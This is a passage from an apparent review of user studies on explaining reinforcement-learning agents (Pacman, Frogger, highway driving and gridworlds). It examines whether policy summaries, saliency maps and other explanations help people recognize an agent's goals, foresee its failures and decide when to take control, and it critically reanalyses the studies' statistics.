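The written descriptions provide weaker evidence overall. An independent coder sorted them into 67 concepts, such as "avoiding ghosts," which the researchers merged into 16 categories. The researchers had decided in advance what a correct description of each agent would contain, and they marked each category as correct, irrelevant or wrong. Descriptions scored higher on average with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with random summaries, but the only reported test compares the two HIGHLIGHTS-DIV groups, one with saliency maps and one without. The group with saliency maps averaged 2.13 and the group without them averaged 1.50, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.088). Most of the difference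 came from people noticing that the agents focus on the area around Pacman, which describes how the agents play rather than their goals.

The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group without maps was also the worst at justifying its answers, averaging 0.66 unjustified explanations per person, compared with 0.38 in the next-highest group. Huber and colleagues treat this as something to follow up, since it didn't recur when people compared agents. Perhaps a few good clips let people pick the right objects from a list without being able to say how they knew.

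### Ranking an agent's priorities

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked participants for more detail about each agent's priorities. For each pair of possible rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent between them. To answer every question correctly, they had to know the order of the agent's priorities as well as its main goal.

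The first study used four simulated highway cars, each rewarded differently for changing lanes, speeding up and driving in the right-most lane. The car called Fast and Furious, for instance, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-most lane. The second study used three Pacman agents. One prioritized ordinary pellets, another power pellets, and the third blue ghosts.

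The correct answers for Pacman were less clear. The maze contains so many ordinary pellets that an agent trained on the unaltered rewards focuses on them, even though each is worth less than a power pellet or a ghost. The researchers therefore had to work out the agents' priorities by examining their Q-values and actions over several full games.

After screening, the highway study had 127 participants and the Pacman study had 159. Some participants saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS (HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in the Pacman study), and others saw randomly chosen clips. Each summary had eight clips in the highway study and five in the Pacman study. Participants ranked the Pacman agents' priorities significantly better with the selected clips (p = 0.002), but the choice of clips made no significant difference for the cars.

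Septon and colleagues suggest that the highway environment is too limited for agents to behave very differently. The choice of importance score may also have contributed. For the cars, they scored each state by its best Q-value minus its worst. A car that crashes loses 3 points and forfeits any further reward because the run ends, so the biggest gaps probably occur when a crash is close. All four cars have good reason to avoid crashing, so a clip of a near miss would reveal little about whether a car prefers speed or the right-hand lane. For Pacman, they used the best Q-value minus the second-best, which favors moments when the agent rates one action well above the rest. They didn't try both formulas in the same game, so the difference in results could equally come from the games.

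Two more groups in each study saw still images of the selected or random states, along with bar charts that break down the Q-value by type of reward. The researchers had trained the agents to learn a separate Q-value for each type and to choose the action with the highest total:

*Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)*

For a car, the three terms would be the expected future rewards from changing lanes, speeding up and being in the right-most lane. The bars therefore show numbers the agent uses to make its decisions.

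In both studies, people who saw the bars did significantly better than people who saw either kind of video. Among those who saw the bars, choosing the states with HIGHLIGHTS rather than at random made no significant overall difference. This is not surprising, because the bars nearly give away the answer. One participant wrote that the graph "clearly shows the preference for normal pills." Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have been too well suited to the task. For predicting a car's next move in traffic, a list of its priorities might have been less useful and the clips more useful.

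The researchers also argue that HIGHLIGHTS helped when an agent's preferences were close together, and give two examples:

| Share of correct answers | Random video | HIGHLIGHTS video | Random states with bars | HIGHLIGHTS states with bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Furious (speeding up over changing lanes) | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Blue-ghost agent (blue ghosts over ordinary pellets) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

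Scores are higher with HIGHLIGHTS in every comparison, but the evidence for a benefit is weaker than this suggests. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would have given a score of about 0.33, and six of the eight scores are below that. For the blue-ghost agent, even the best group did no better than guessing. HIGHLIGHTS may have made people less likely to be misled about that agent's priorities, but most of them still didn't recognize those priorities. Septon and colleagues also singled out these two cases after finding no overall benefit from adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars. For Fast and Furious, the 95 percent confidence intervals of the two groups with bars overlap considerably (0.41 to 0.69 with HIGHLIGHTS and 0.34 to 0.54 without).

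### Identifying a goal from one decision

Towers and colleagues gave people much less information, because each explanation concerned a single decision. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents. One earned a reward for each dot it ate, and another for eating energy pills (power pellets) and ghosts. The third earned half a point for every step it survived, while the fourth lost half a point for every step, so its best strategy was to die quickly. They included this last goal to see whether people could recognize behavior that would be irrational for a human player.

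One hundred participants each answered four questions with each of four types of explanation. For each question, they chose the agent's goal from a list of four.

| Explanation of the decision | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
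| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

These results are only indirect evidence about policy summaries, because a summary covers many situations and the video is much like one clip from a summary. Still, people who saw just one such clip identified the goal about half the time. With the videos, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four answers right, whereas we would expect about 5 to do so by guessing. People might have done better with several clips from different situations, but Towers and colleagues didn't test that.

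The averages for the other explanations somewhat overstate how well people recognized the agents' goals. With the reward forecasts, people recognized the agent that was trying to die 50.5 percent of the time, but averaged about 30 percent on the other three goals. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus signs alone. With the descriptions of the next action, they scored 46.5 percent on the survival goal and about 23 percent on the rest. They chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers, although it was correct in only about 100, so much of their success on that goal came from choosing it often.

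The saliency maps seem to have misled people consistently, since the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from those a neural network relies on. A person who sees an agent attending to a ghost might conclude that the agent is trying to eat the ghost, when it could equally be trying to avoid it.

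People also confused the agents' goals when they watched videos. They recognized the agent that goes after energy pills and ghosts 69.3 percent of the time, but the dot-eating agent only 40.5 percent of the time. They thought the dot-eating agent was after energy pills and ghosts slightly more often than they gave the correct answer (46 times against 41). An agent that eats every dot in its path will also run into energy pills, and one short video may not show which it was aiming for. In 28 cases, people thought the agent that was trying to die was after energy pills and ghosts, perhaps because both agents move toward ghosts. A summary with a wider range of clips could help people tell such agents apart by showing, for example, whether Pacman still approaches ghosts when it can't eat them.

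### Matching a summary to an agent

An accurate written summary could avoid some of this ambiguity by stating the agent's goal. SySLLM has a language model summarize a transcript of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so the summary can describe how well the agent performs as well as what it does. According to its summary of the agent with the wide view in the door-unlocking task, the agent turns toward the nearest key or door and usually finishes in 15 to 25 steps.

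When a transcript is too long for the language model to read at once, SySLLM divides it into parts, has the model summarize each one, and then has it summarize the summaries. SySLLM was used this way for agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, where players gather materials and make tools. The final summary could omit a habit that recurs throughout the transcript but is too rare to stand out in any one part.

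To check the summaries for accuracy, the researchers asked graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning to watch about two minutes of each agent's behavior and write their own summaries. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered about 84 percent of the points these experts made, counting partial matches as half. The experts then judged the SySLLM points they hadn't made themselves, and they supported about 84 percent of SySLLM's points. For example, all three experts rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles," although it sounds like a reasonable description of an agent that rarely hits walls.

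The researchers then tested whether people could recognize an agent from a summary. They recruited 200 people and kept 192. The test used three agents from the door-unlocking task: the one with the wide view (which they call goal-directed), the short-sighted one, and one that moves at random. Each participant did the matching task with either SySLLM's text or a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of 20 clips.

People did better than guessing with both formats, and the difference between formats was not significant for any of the agents. The 2025 version of *From Actions to Words* gives the following results:

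| Agent | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Short-sighted | 1.39 | 0.39 |

Neither format was consistently better, but the researchers don't specify whether they divided the odds for text by the odds for video or the reverse. If they divided text by video, people did somewhat better with video on the first two agents and with text on the third. If they did the reverse, text was somewhat better on the first two and video on the third.

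The 2026 conference version of *From Actions to Words* describes the same 192 participants but omits the odds ratios, reporting only that the differences were not significant. Both versions state in their introductions that people did "equally well or better" with the text. The results don't support either half of that claim very well. Text had no significant advantage for any agent, and the study was too small to show that the formats are equally good. For the goal-directed agent, the published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.2 to 1.6, which is consistent with a large difference.

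The two versions also report different temperatures for the language model, 0.2 in the 2025 version and 0.5 in the 2026 one. Temperature controls how much the model's output varies. Since the participants and results appear to be the same, it isn't clear which setting produced the summaries that people read.

The order of the tasks makes the tie between text and video harder to interpret. Before the matching task, every participant had watched two minutes of either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent, then seen both a text and a video summary of it to say which they preferred. When that agent came up again in the matching task, participants could draw on all of this, whichever format they were using. This would tend to hide any difference between the formats, and it makes both groups' better-than-guessing results less impressive.

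Only the random agent was new to everyone, and people could pick it out without recognizing any goal. According to SySLLM's summary, it repeatedly opens and closes doors and picks up keys only to drop them, which should be easy to spot in a video. The other two agents share a goal, so knowing it wouldn't help anyone tell them apart. The matching task therefore mainly tests whether people can recognize how an agent behaves, and a person could do well on it without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve.

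## Anticipating failures and deciding when to take control

Someone who supervises an agent needs to know when it is about to fail. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, built a simulated car that drives well in three lanes of a highway and badly in the leftmost one. A person can take over at any moment, but every takeover carries a penalty. Suppose the car makes 20 decisions, five of them in the leftmost lane. Each decision the car makes in that lane loses 5 points, and each decision the person takes over loses 1 point. Never taking over loses 25 points, always taking over loses 20, and taking over only in the leftmost lane loses 5.

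A person who learns only that the car is flawed can cut the loss from 25 points to 20, but cutting it to 5 requires knowing where the car fails. Experiments don't always separate these two kinds of knowledge, because people who distrust a policy in general also take control more often where it fails.

### Errors in what a policy treats as critical

Huang and colleagues hoped that people could judge a policy by whether its critical states, where it strongly prefers a few actions, made sense. People supervising the agent could also compare each new situation with those states to decide when to take control. They could ignore situations where the choice of action hardly matters. If the choice does matter and the agent acted well in similar critical states, they could leave the agent in control. If it matters but none of the critical states were similar, the agent may never have learned that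 the situation is important, and they should take control.

To find out how people react to different errors, the researchers tested 72 people with hand-built sets of critical states for Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. Participants first looked at six positions and said whether it was critical to move in a particular way. They agreed that it was in only two, where the ball had almost reached the paddle. Each of six groups then got a different introduction to the policy:

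- One group saw it act correctly in critical positions.
- One saw a set that left out positions where the paddle has to move up immediately.
- Two saw a set with a superfluous position, where the paddle still had time. In one of these groups the position was at least mildly urgent.
- One saw the policy take the wrong action in a critical position.
- One saw no positions and learned only that the policy wins 95 percent of the time.

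Finally, participants said whether they would take control in each of the six original positions.

Seeing the wrong action had by far the strongest effect. Compared with the group that saw only correct behavior, people who saw the wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to deploy it, and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). They also took control more often in one of the two critical positions (p = 0.05) and in an only weakly critical position (p < 0.01). The extra takeovers in the weakly critical position suggest that the mistake lowered their opinion of the policy as a whole.

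Missing and superfluous critical states made no significant difference to people's ratings. People shown these sets took control somewhat more often in the two critical positions, but that difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.11). For the missing state, even a significant rise in both positions would not have fit the theory well. The set without upward moves should have made people take control when the paddle had to move up, but not in the other critical position, which the set covered, so a rise in both looks more like a general loss of trust.

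With about 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed moderate effects. If six of 12 people took control after seeing correct behavior, at least 11 of 12 in another group would have had to do so for the researchers' test to give a p-value below 0.05. People also have a good reason not to read much into a missing state, since any short summary leaves things out. In the researchers' driving study, ten pictures represented about 1,000 critical states, so a viewer couldn't tell whether a state was missing because of the policy or because of how the pictures were selected.

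Almost half of the people who saw only correct behavior still took control in critical positions, although they tended to do so less than the group that knew only the 95 percent figure. By the researchers' reasoning, these takeovers were unnecessary. But participants faced no penalty for answering "yes", so they may have done so out of caution.

### A better and a worse driving policy

The driving study used critical states from two trained policies. The better policy had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 steps on average, while the worse one had trained for 3,000 and crashed once every 640. Some crashes were unavoidable because the car could only steer and all the other cars were slower. The worse policy crashed only about 9 percent more often, but it failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better policy had learned to handle. It also treated some noncritical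 situations as critical.

Sixty people learned about both policies in one of three ways. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, another saw a minute of uninterrupted driving, and the third saw what the policies did in random states. Everyone then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). This group also tended to report more trust in the better policy, but the differences were not significant. People did agree more with the better policy's choice of critical states (p = 0.01).

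The test of whether people took control pooled their answers about all seven critical situations, so it can't show whether they took control in the right ones. Suppose people would take control from the better policy 40 percent of the time in every situation, and the worse policy fails in two of the seven. One group might distrust the worse policy in general and take control 54 percent of the time in every situation. Another might know where it fails and take control 90 percent of the time in those two situations and 40 percent in the rest. Both groups would average about 54 percent, but the second would catch far more failures with fewer needless takeovers.

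Huang and colleagues name two of the seven situations as ones where the worse policy fails and the better one succeeds. They could have tested whether people took control from the worse policy especially in those two, but they don't report doing so. They say that people consistently took control more from the worse policy, which fits general distrust at least as well as knowledge of its failures. General distrust wouldn't be much use here, because the policies' overall crash rates are so similar that a supervisor would benefit mainly from knowing the few situations where they differ.

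The p-value probably also overstates the evidence. The reported degrees of freedom (2 and 777) correspond to 840 separate answers, from 60 people judging two policies in seven situations. The test accounts for some people taking control more often than others, but not for one person's low opinion of the worse policy affecting all seven of their answers about it, so it counts that opinion seven times.

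People who saw critical states also took control from both policies less often than the other two groups did (p = 0.006 for the overall effect of what people saw). Huang and colleagues count this as building trust, and it would avoid needless takeovers in situations that a policy handles well. But if they also took control less often in the two situations where the worse policy fails, people who saw critical states would have let more failures through than people who watched random clips. The researchers define appropriate trust as trusting the better policy more than the worse one, so a group can do well by that definition while trusting both policies too much.

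Huang and colleagues leave open whether people should trust a policy that performs very well even though its critical states look wrong. They suspect people shouldn't, because such a policy will probably fail somewhere outside its training conditions. That seems reasonable, but the driving study didn't test it.

### Choosing which of two moments needs help

Menkes and colleagues showed participants pairs of paused scenes of the car that drove badly in the leftmost lane and asked in which scene they would take over. Participants had to choose exactly one scene from each pair, so general distrust of the car didn't help them answer correctly. Only five of the ten questions counted, because in the others neither scene was clearly the right choice.

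The researchers chose clips by how well a simple model could learn to copy the car from them. For each candidate summary of five episodes, they trained a model to predict the car's actions using only that summary. They then scored the summary by

*average of log P(a | s)*

over states from other episodes, where *P(a | s)* is the probability that the model gives to the action *a* that the car really took in state *s*. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines parts of the best summaries so far, searched for high scores. The method assumes a reader who matches new cases to examples, as Lage and colleagues' IL reader does.

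The 160 participants saw either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary. Those who saw the high-scoring one did significantly better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognize that the car needed help in the leftmost lane. This is more direct evidence that a summary can help people locate a failure than anything in the driving study by Huang and colleagues. But a deliberately low-scoring summary is a weak baseline. It could be worse than ordinary footage, and it may have contained little driving in the leftmost lane, giving people little chance to discover the flaw. The study had no random summaries and no group without a summary.

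The flaw was also unusually easy to describe, because the car drove badly in one visible part of the road and repeated the same behavior there. An earlier pilot suggests that people may struggle with less obvious patterns. Participants had to pick out the summarized car from cars with different policies, and those who had seen collisions in the summary tended to choose scenes with collisions, regardless of the car's speed or lane changes. Crashes are easy to remember, but that doesn't help much unless people also notice what led to them.

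### Which moments show where an agent needs practice

Menkes and colleagues compared better and worse examples of one kind of summary. Sequeira and Gervasio compared eleven kinds, built from different "interestingness elements," to find out which ones help people see an agent's limitations. They trained three agents to play Frogger and then had each play 2,000 test games:

| Agent | Design | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
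|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | Tuned to play well | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | Notices cars from too far away and crosses too cautiously | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | Loses 10,000 points for dying in the river, where the others lose 200 | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

Six kinds of summary each showed a single type of moment: the frequent, infrequent, certain and uncertain moments described earlier, plus favorable and adverse ones. The agent values a favorable moment at least as highly as any state that can come next, and an adverse moment no more highly than any of them. Three more kinds combined opposites, such as frequent and infrequent moments, and another had a clip of each of the six types. The last was a single unbroken sequence in which the agent gets from an adverse moment to a favorable one. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds each.

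Sequeira and Gervasio analyzed answers from 77 people. Each person saw six of the eleven kinds of summary, always with clips of all three agents side by side, and believed that the players were human. For each player, they marked where it needed more practice: the river, the grass in the middle, the road or the grass at the bottom. The researchers then compared the distribution of these answers with the distribution of the agent's deaths, on a scale from 0 (the two match) to 1 (they differ as much as possible).

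| Moments shown | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Adverse | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Certain | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Uncertain | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Frequent | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Infrequent | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Favorable and adverse | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
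| One of each | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Single sequence | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Summaries that combined frequent and infrequent moments worked best overall, showing people both what the agent normally does and some of the rare situations where it gets into trouble. With infrequent moments alone, people were badly wrong about the high-vision agent. They also judged all three agents less accurately from one clip of each type than from the frequent and infrequent pair. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the mixture confused people, and that it made the agents look worse than they were because half the clips showed rare situations or moments of uncertainty.

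Some summaries could have helped someone decide which agent needed more training, but not what to train it on. Participants also rated how much help each agent needed, and the researchers compared the pattern of ratings across the three agents with how many lives each one lost. The certain-moments and single-sequence summaries both scored 0.02, nearly a perfect match. But when people used the same clips to say where the high-vision agent needed practice, the scores were worse, at 0.63 and 0.32.

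The differences between summaries call for some caution. Sequeira and Gervasio tested whether the kind of summary changed people's answers, and it often did, but they didn't test whether accuracy differed significantly between kinds. Each accuracy score comes from about 40 people and one set of clips per agent. The study also had no random summary and no group without a summary. Frequent moments are the closest to random clips, and people did fairly well with them on this question.

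### An agent that never enters the river

None of the eleven summaries helped people identify the fear-water agent's real weakness. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, the agent has the most difficulty jumping onto logs when it reaches the river, but people thought it needed practice about equally everywhere. The researchers attribute this to the agent's monotonous behavior, so the selection methods had little variety to choose from.

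The scores in the table don't measure this failure, however. The researchers used where the agent died as the correct answer to where it needs practice, and the agent never dies in the river because it never jumps in. A participant who noticed the agent avoiding the river and answered "river" would have made the score worse. The measure also leaves out lives lost by running out of moves, which made up 70 percent of the high-vision agent's losses.

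Another measure compares ratings with actual performance for each agent separately, and it has a similar problem. For the fear-water agent, the scores are 0.98 or 0.99 on every question and with every summary, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. The researchers modeled both the ratings and the agent's results as bell curves. But this agent lost exactly three lives in every game and never got past the first level, so the curve for its results has practically no width. The distance between a curve that narrow and any ordinary spread of ratings is close to 1 even if people are right on average, so these scores don't measure whether people understood the agent.

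The agent still illustrates a difficulty for summaries. It never jumps onto a log, so no clip can show it dying on one. Viewers have to infer the weakness from something the agent never does, which is much easier if they already know that a good player has to cross the river.

### Failures outside the recorded footage

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) studied a case where the missing behavior matters even more. Their agent has learned to reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms. During training it always starts in the top-left room, but after deployment it may start in another room, and it often fails when it does.

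Clips from an agent's familiar starting room don't show what it will do in another room. A well-trained agent takes nearly the same route to the goal every time, so it may never enter that other room. If it doesn't, even the complete recording contains no footage of the agent there, so no rule for choosing clips can help, including importance scores, diversity rules and random sampling.

Frost and colleagues therefore change what the agent does before they record the clips:

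1. The agent starts as usual, and the program pauses it at a random point.
2. A separate exploring program takes over and steers it to a different part of the environment.
3. The agent resumes control from there.
4. The viewer watches what it does next.

The exploring program is meant to reach all accessible states equally often. Placing the agent directly in random states would be simpler, but in many environments some of those states could never occur, so the agent's behavior in them would be irrelevant. In the experiment, the researchers wrote the program by hand, using their knowledge of the map. In a more complicated environment, a program would have to learn how to explore, and might do it badly.

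Participants watched ten trajectories. One group saw random runs from the usual room, another saw runs from that room containing the ten states where the policy was most certain of its action, and the third saw the deliberately diverse ones. Each participant then answered ten questions, either all about behavior or all about success. For the behavior questions, they saw the agent in a new starting room and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. For the success questions, they predicted whether it would reach its goal.

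| Trajectories shown | Correct behavior | Correct prediction of success |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Diverse | 36% | 69% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

On the behavior questions, people who saw diverse trajectories did significantly better than the other two groups, although each group had only ten people. But the diverse-trajectory group barely beat guessing, and most of the difference came from how badly the other groups did. Someone who guessed would have been right eight times as often as the people who saw random trajectories.

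This is probably because one of the two incorrect videos showed a policy that always succeeds in the new room. People who had watched the agent succeed ten times in a row would expect it to succeed again, and Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. An accurate summary of familiar situations therefore made them confident in the wrong prediction. The diverse trajectories seem to have corrected that assumption without teaching people what the agent would do instead, even though several clips showed the agent in the relevant part of the grid.

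The groups, which had 17 to 21 people each, did not differ significantly on the success questions. A score of 69 percent is better than random guessing, but always predicting failure might have done better still. The researchers used two policies for this task, each of which could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, a person who always predicted failure would have been right 75 percent of the time.

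In a related journal article, *Explaining robot policies*, Watkins, Huang and colleagues (2021) conclude that showing states a robot doesn't visit naturally is more effective when the robot will face different conditions after training. The results from the four rooms only partly support this. Diverse trajectories can prevent a serious misunderstanding, but these participants still couldn't reliably predict what the agent would do or whether it would succeed.

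The method also covers only some changes in conditions. In principle, it works if the agent starts somewhere new but reachable, or if a small change sends it somewhere it doesn't usually go. It can't help with places the agent could never have reached during training, or with a change that affects every move, such as ice on all the floors. To cover that kind of change, somebody would have to anticipate it and record the agent under it.

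### Tracing a failure to its trigger

Even when a recording contains failures, the selected clips may leave out what causes them. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) gave 13 graduate students a simulated car that drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, and from then on tried to hit other cars. The students knew what the car was doing wrong and had to work out what triggered it.

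Five students could watch up to 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, in order of importance. The other eight used ASQ-IT, which retrieves clips on request. Users use menus to specify how a clip should start and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, they can ask for clips that start with the car in the third lane and above another car.

Before using either system for this task, every student watched two clips that included the trigger and proposed explanations. Four of the five students in the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group included the exact trigger among their proposals, compared with two of the eight in the ASQ-IT group. Only one of the five gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with four of the eight. Three students in the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group had proposed the exact trigger at first but, after watching dozens of clips of important moments, settled on a broader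 answer that was only partly correct.

Some decline was likely, because students could list several triggers at first but had to commit to one at the end. With 13 people, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. One of the system's designers also conducted all the interviews. But the students' explanations suggest a real problem with the clips. The most important moments tended to come just before a crash, and the clips didn't always go back far enough to include the trigger.

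Testing an explanation also requires clips where nothing goes wrong. To find out whether the second lane matters, a person has to see what the car does when it is above another car in a different lane. ASQ-IT users could request that comparison, while the others saw it only if their clips happened to include it. One student complained that the lack of variety made it "hard to refute hypotheses." A summary of important moments may therefore help people notice that something is wrong but give them little help in working out when it will happen.

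How people review the footage may also matter. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) studied a structured review process in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. They suggest that when people who know the task label what they see, it may help them move from individual instances of a bug to a more general description. A supervisor needs that general description because the next failure is unlikely to look exactly like the last one.

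### From finding a fault to fixing it

In a study in *ACTER* (2024), people saw examples of car crashes with explanations of how the car could have avoided them. One group learned which earlier action to change and what to change it to, while the other learned only which action to change. People then identified the correct action in test cases 42.59 percent of the time with the full explanation and 42.22 percent of the time with the partial one. Learning what the car should have done in the example crashes apparently didn't help people identify the correct action in new ones.

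Olson and colleagues (2021) found a more encouraging result with an agent that played the game Space Invaders without being able to see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified this flaw rose from 57 to 90 percent after they saw counterfactual states, which are game screens altered so that the agent would choose a different action, as reported by Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents*. Counterfactual states help reveal this kind of flaw because an agent that can't see its ship won't react when the ship moves, which may be hard to notice in ordinary clips.

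Rachum and colleagues propose to test explanations by whether they help someone repair a broken agent. In their planned benchmark, a language model that writes code receives a deliberately damaged agent and one explanation method. The damage might be a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, or an agent trained on summer weather and used in winter. After the attempted repair, the score is

*(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_original − P_broken)*

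where each *P* is the agent's performance at that stage. A score of 0 means that the repair achieved nothing and a score of 1 means that it restored the original performance. The researchers will then subtract the score that the same model gets without any explanation.

This comparison would fill a gap in the human studies, most of which lack a no-summary group. An explanation would also count as harmful if it led the model to the wrong part of the problem, which Rachum and colleagues expect to happen at least once. But the benchmark had no results as of August 2026, and they plan to start with the first three or four methods on their list, where HIGHLIGHTS comes last. They also acknowledge that a language model may use an explanation differently from a person. The difference could be especially large for video summaries, since a person may notice an odd movement in a clip that a model working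 mainly from code and text would miss.

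## Participants' confidence and satisfaction compared with their performance

A driver who thinks they understand a self-driving car will probably leave it in control, whether or not they are right. A summary that made people more confident without making them more accurate could do harm. In several of the studies described above, participants also rated how sure they were, how much they trusted their own assessments, or how much they liked the explanation, so we can compare these ratings with the same people's performance.

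### Confidence in choosing a player

After each choice between two Pacman players, Amir and Amir asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 7. In the table, the closest pair is the players trained for 200 and 400 games, the middle pair is 400 and 2,000, and the most unequal pair is 200 and 2,000.

| Comparison | Significantly better choices | Significantly higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips, Experiment 1 | All three pairs | Middle and most unequal pairs |
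| HIGHLIGHTS against random, Experiment 1 | Middle pair | One of the other two pairs (and lower on the remaining one) |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random, Experiment 2 | All three pairs | None |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random, Experiment 2 | All three pairs combined | Most unequal pair |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, Experiment 2 | Closest pair | Closest and most unequal pairs |

The second row is vague because Amir and Amir appear to have mislabeled a result. They report that people making the "low-difficulty" comparison were more confident with random summaries (p = 0.008), and then that people making the same comparison were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.016). One of these results presumably belongs to the closest pair. Either way, confidence differed on the two pairs where accuracy didn't differ significantly, but not on the middle pair, where HIGHLIGHTS improved people's choices.

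Confidence and accuracy match most closely in the first row. After watching the first clips of a game, people typically explained their choice with a general impression of the player, so perhaps they could tell that they had little information.

Amir and Amir are right to conclude only that confidence might not correlate with ability, because they compared average confidence between kinds of summary, which is a weak way to look for a link. Suppose people rate their confidence at 6 when they are right and 4 when they are wrong, and a better summary raises their success rate from 60 to 80 percent. Their average confidence would rise only from 5.2 to 5.6, and a study with 40 or 48 people could easily miss that difference. But HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made people more confident than HIGHLIGHTS on the most unequal pair without significantly improving their choices, so confidence probably also depends on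 other things.

### Confidence in identifying a goal

Towers and colleagues examined the link between confidence and accuracy more directly by having their 100 participants rate their confidence in every answer about a Ms. Pacman agent's goal. This gave 400 ratings for each type of explanation. The table merges the two lowest of the five confidence levels, and also the two highest. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

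| Explanation | Correct when unconfident | Correct when neutral | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 38% of 37 answers | 49% of 92 | 57% of 271 |
| Forecast of rewards | 35% of 88 | 33% of 132 | 37% of 180 |
| Sentence about the next action | 33% of 51 | 29% of 129 | 28% of 220 |
| Saliency map | 18% of 97 | 25% of 115 | 24% of 188 |

With the videos, people who were more confident were more often right. Towers and colleagues describe the opposite relationship for the sentences, where accuracy falls as confidence rises. That decline is slight and comes almost entirely from the lowest and highest confidence levels. At the three middle levels, which cover 343 of the 400 answers, accuracy stayed between 28.6 and 29.7 percent. A test for a trend across all five levels would give a p-value of about 0.03 for the videos and 0.19 for the sentences, even if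 we treat each person's four answers as independent. So confidence was somewhat informative with the videos, and with the sentences it was probably uninformative rather than misleading.

A bigger concern is that people were highly confident even when their accuracy was close to chance. With the sentences, people were confident or very confident in 220 answers and got 61 of them right. With the saliency maps, 45 of 188 such answers were right. Answers that people call "confident" should be right more often than guesses, even though the label doesn't stand for an exact probability.

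After the four questions on each type of explanation, participants rated their overall confidence, how easy it had been to identify the goals, and how well the explanation had helped them understand. The videos were the best method and got the highest average on all three ratings, but the ratings were a poor guide to how much better they were. On a five-point scale, the videos averaged 3.56 for understanding and the sentences 3.50, although people were right 53.0 percent of the time with the videos and 28.7 percent with the sentences. At every level of all three ratings, people using videos were over 20 percentage points more accurate than those using sentences, so the same rating doesn't mean the same thing for different explanations. Perhaps people were partly rating how easy the sentences were to read.

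The reward forecasts ranked last in all three ratings but second in accuracy. Towers and colleagues suggest that people found them hard because they require some idea of what a reward is and how an agent learns from it. Much of the forecasts' accuracy came from the minus signs that identified one of the four goals, so the mismatch is less striking than it looks.

Pierson likewise found that people's trust in their assessments of Ms. Pacman agents didn't directly correlate with how well they did, and recommended measuring trust and effectiveness separately.

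### What viewers don't know is missing

Amir and Amir suggest that the mismatch arises because people see only a short summary and may think it was enough, since they don't know what it left out. If no clip shows a ghost catching the player, for example, they may assume this never happens.

The experiments didn't test this explanation directly, but a second task in them bears on it. Participants saw two summaries of the same player side by side, one made with HIGHLIGHTS and one with another method, and rated which was more helpful on a scale where 4 meant no preference. Comparing two summaries lets people notice that one lacks something, which they can't do with a single summary. If the explanation is right, these preferences should follow the summaries' quality more closely than confidence does.

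For the strongest player, participants in the first experiment preferred HIGHLIGHTS to both the first clips (median rating 7, p < 0.001) and random clips (median 6, p = 0.009). One participant found the HIGHLIGHTS summary "better for showing how good they were at leading the ghosts." In the second experiment, participants again preferred HIGHLIGHTS to random clips for this player, but the preference was only just significant (median 5, p = 0.05).

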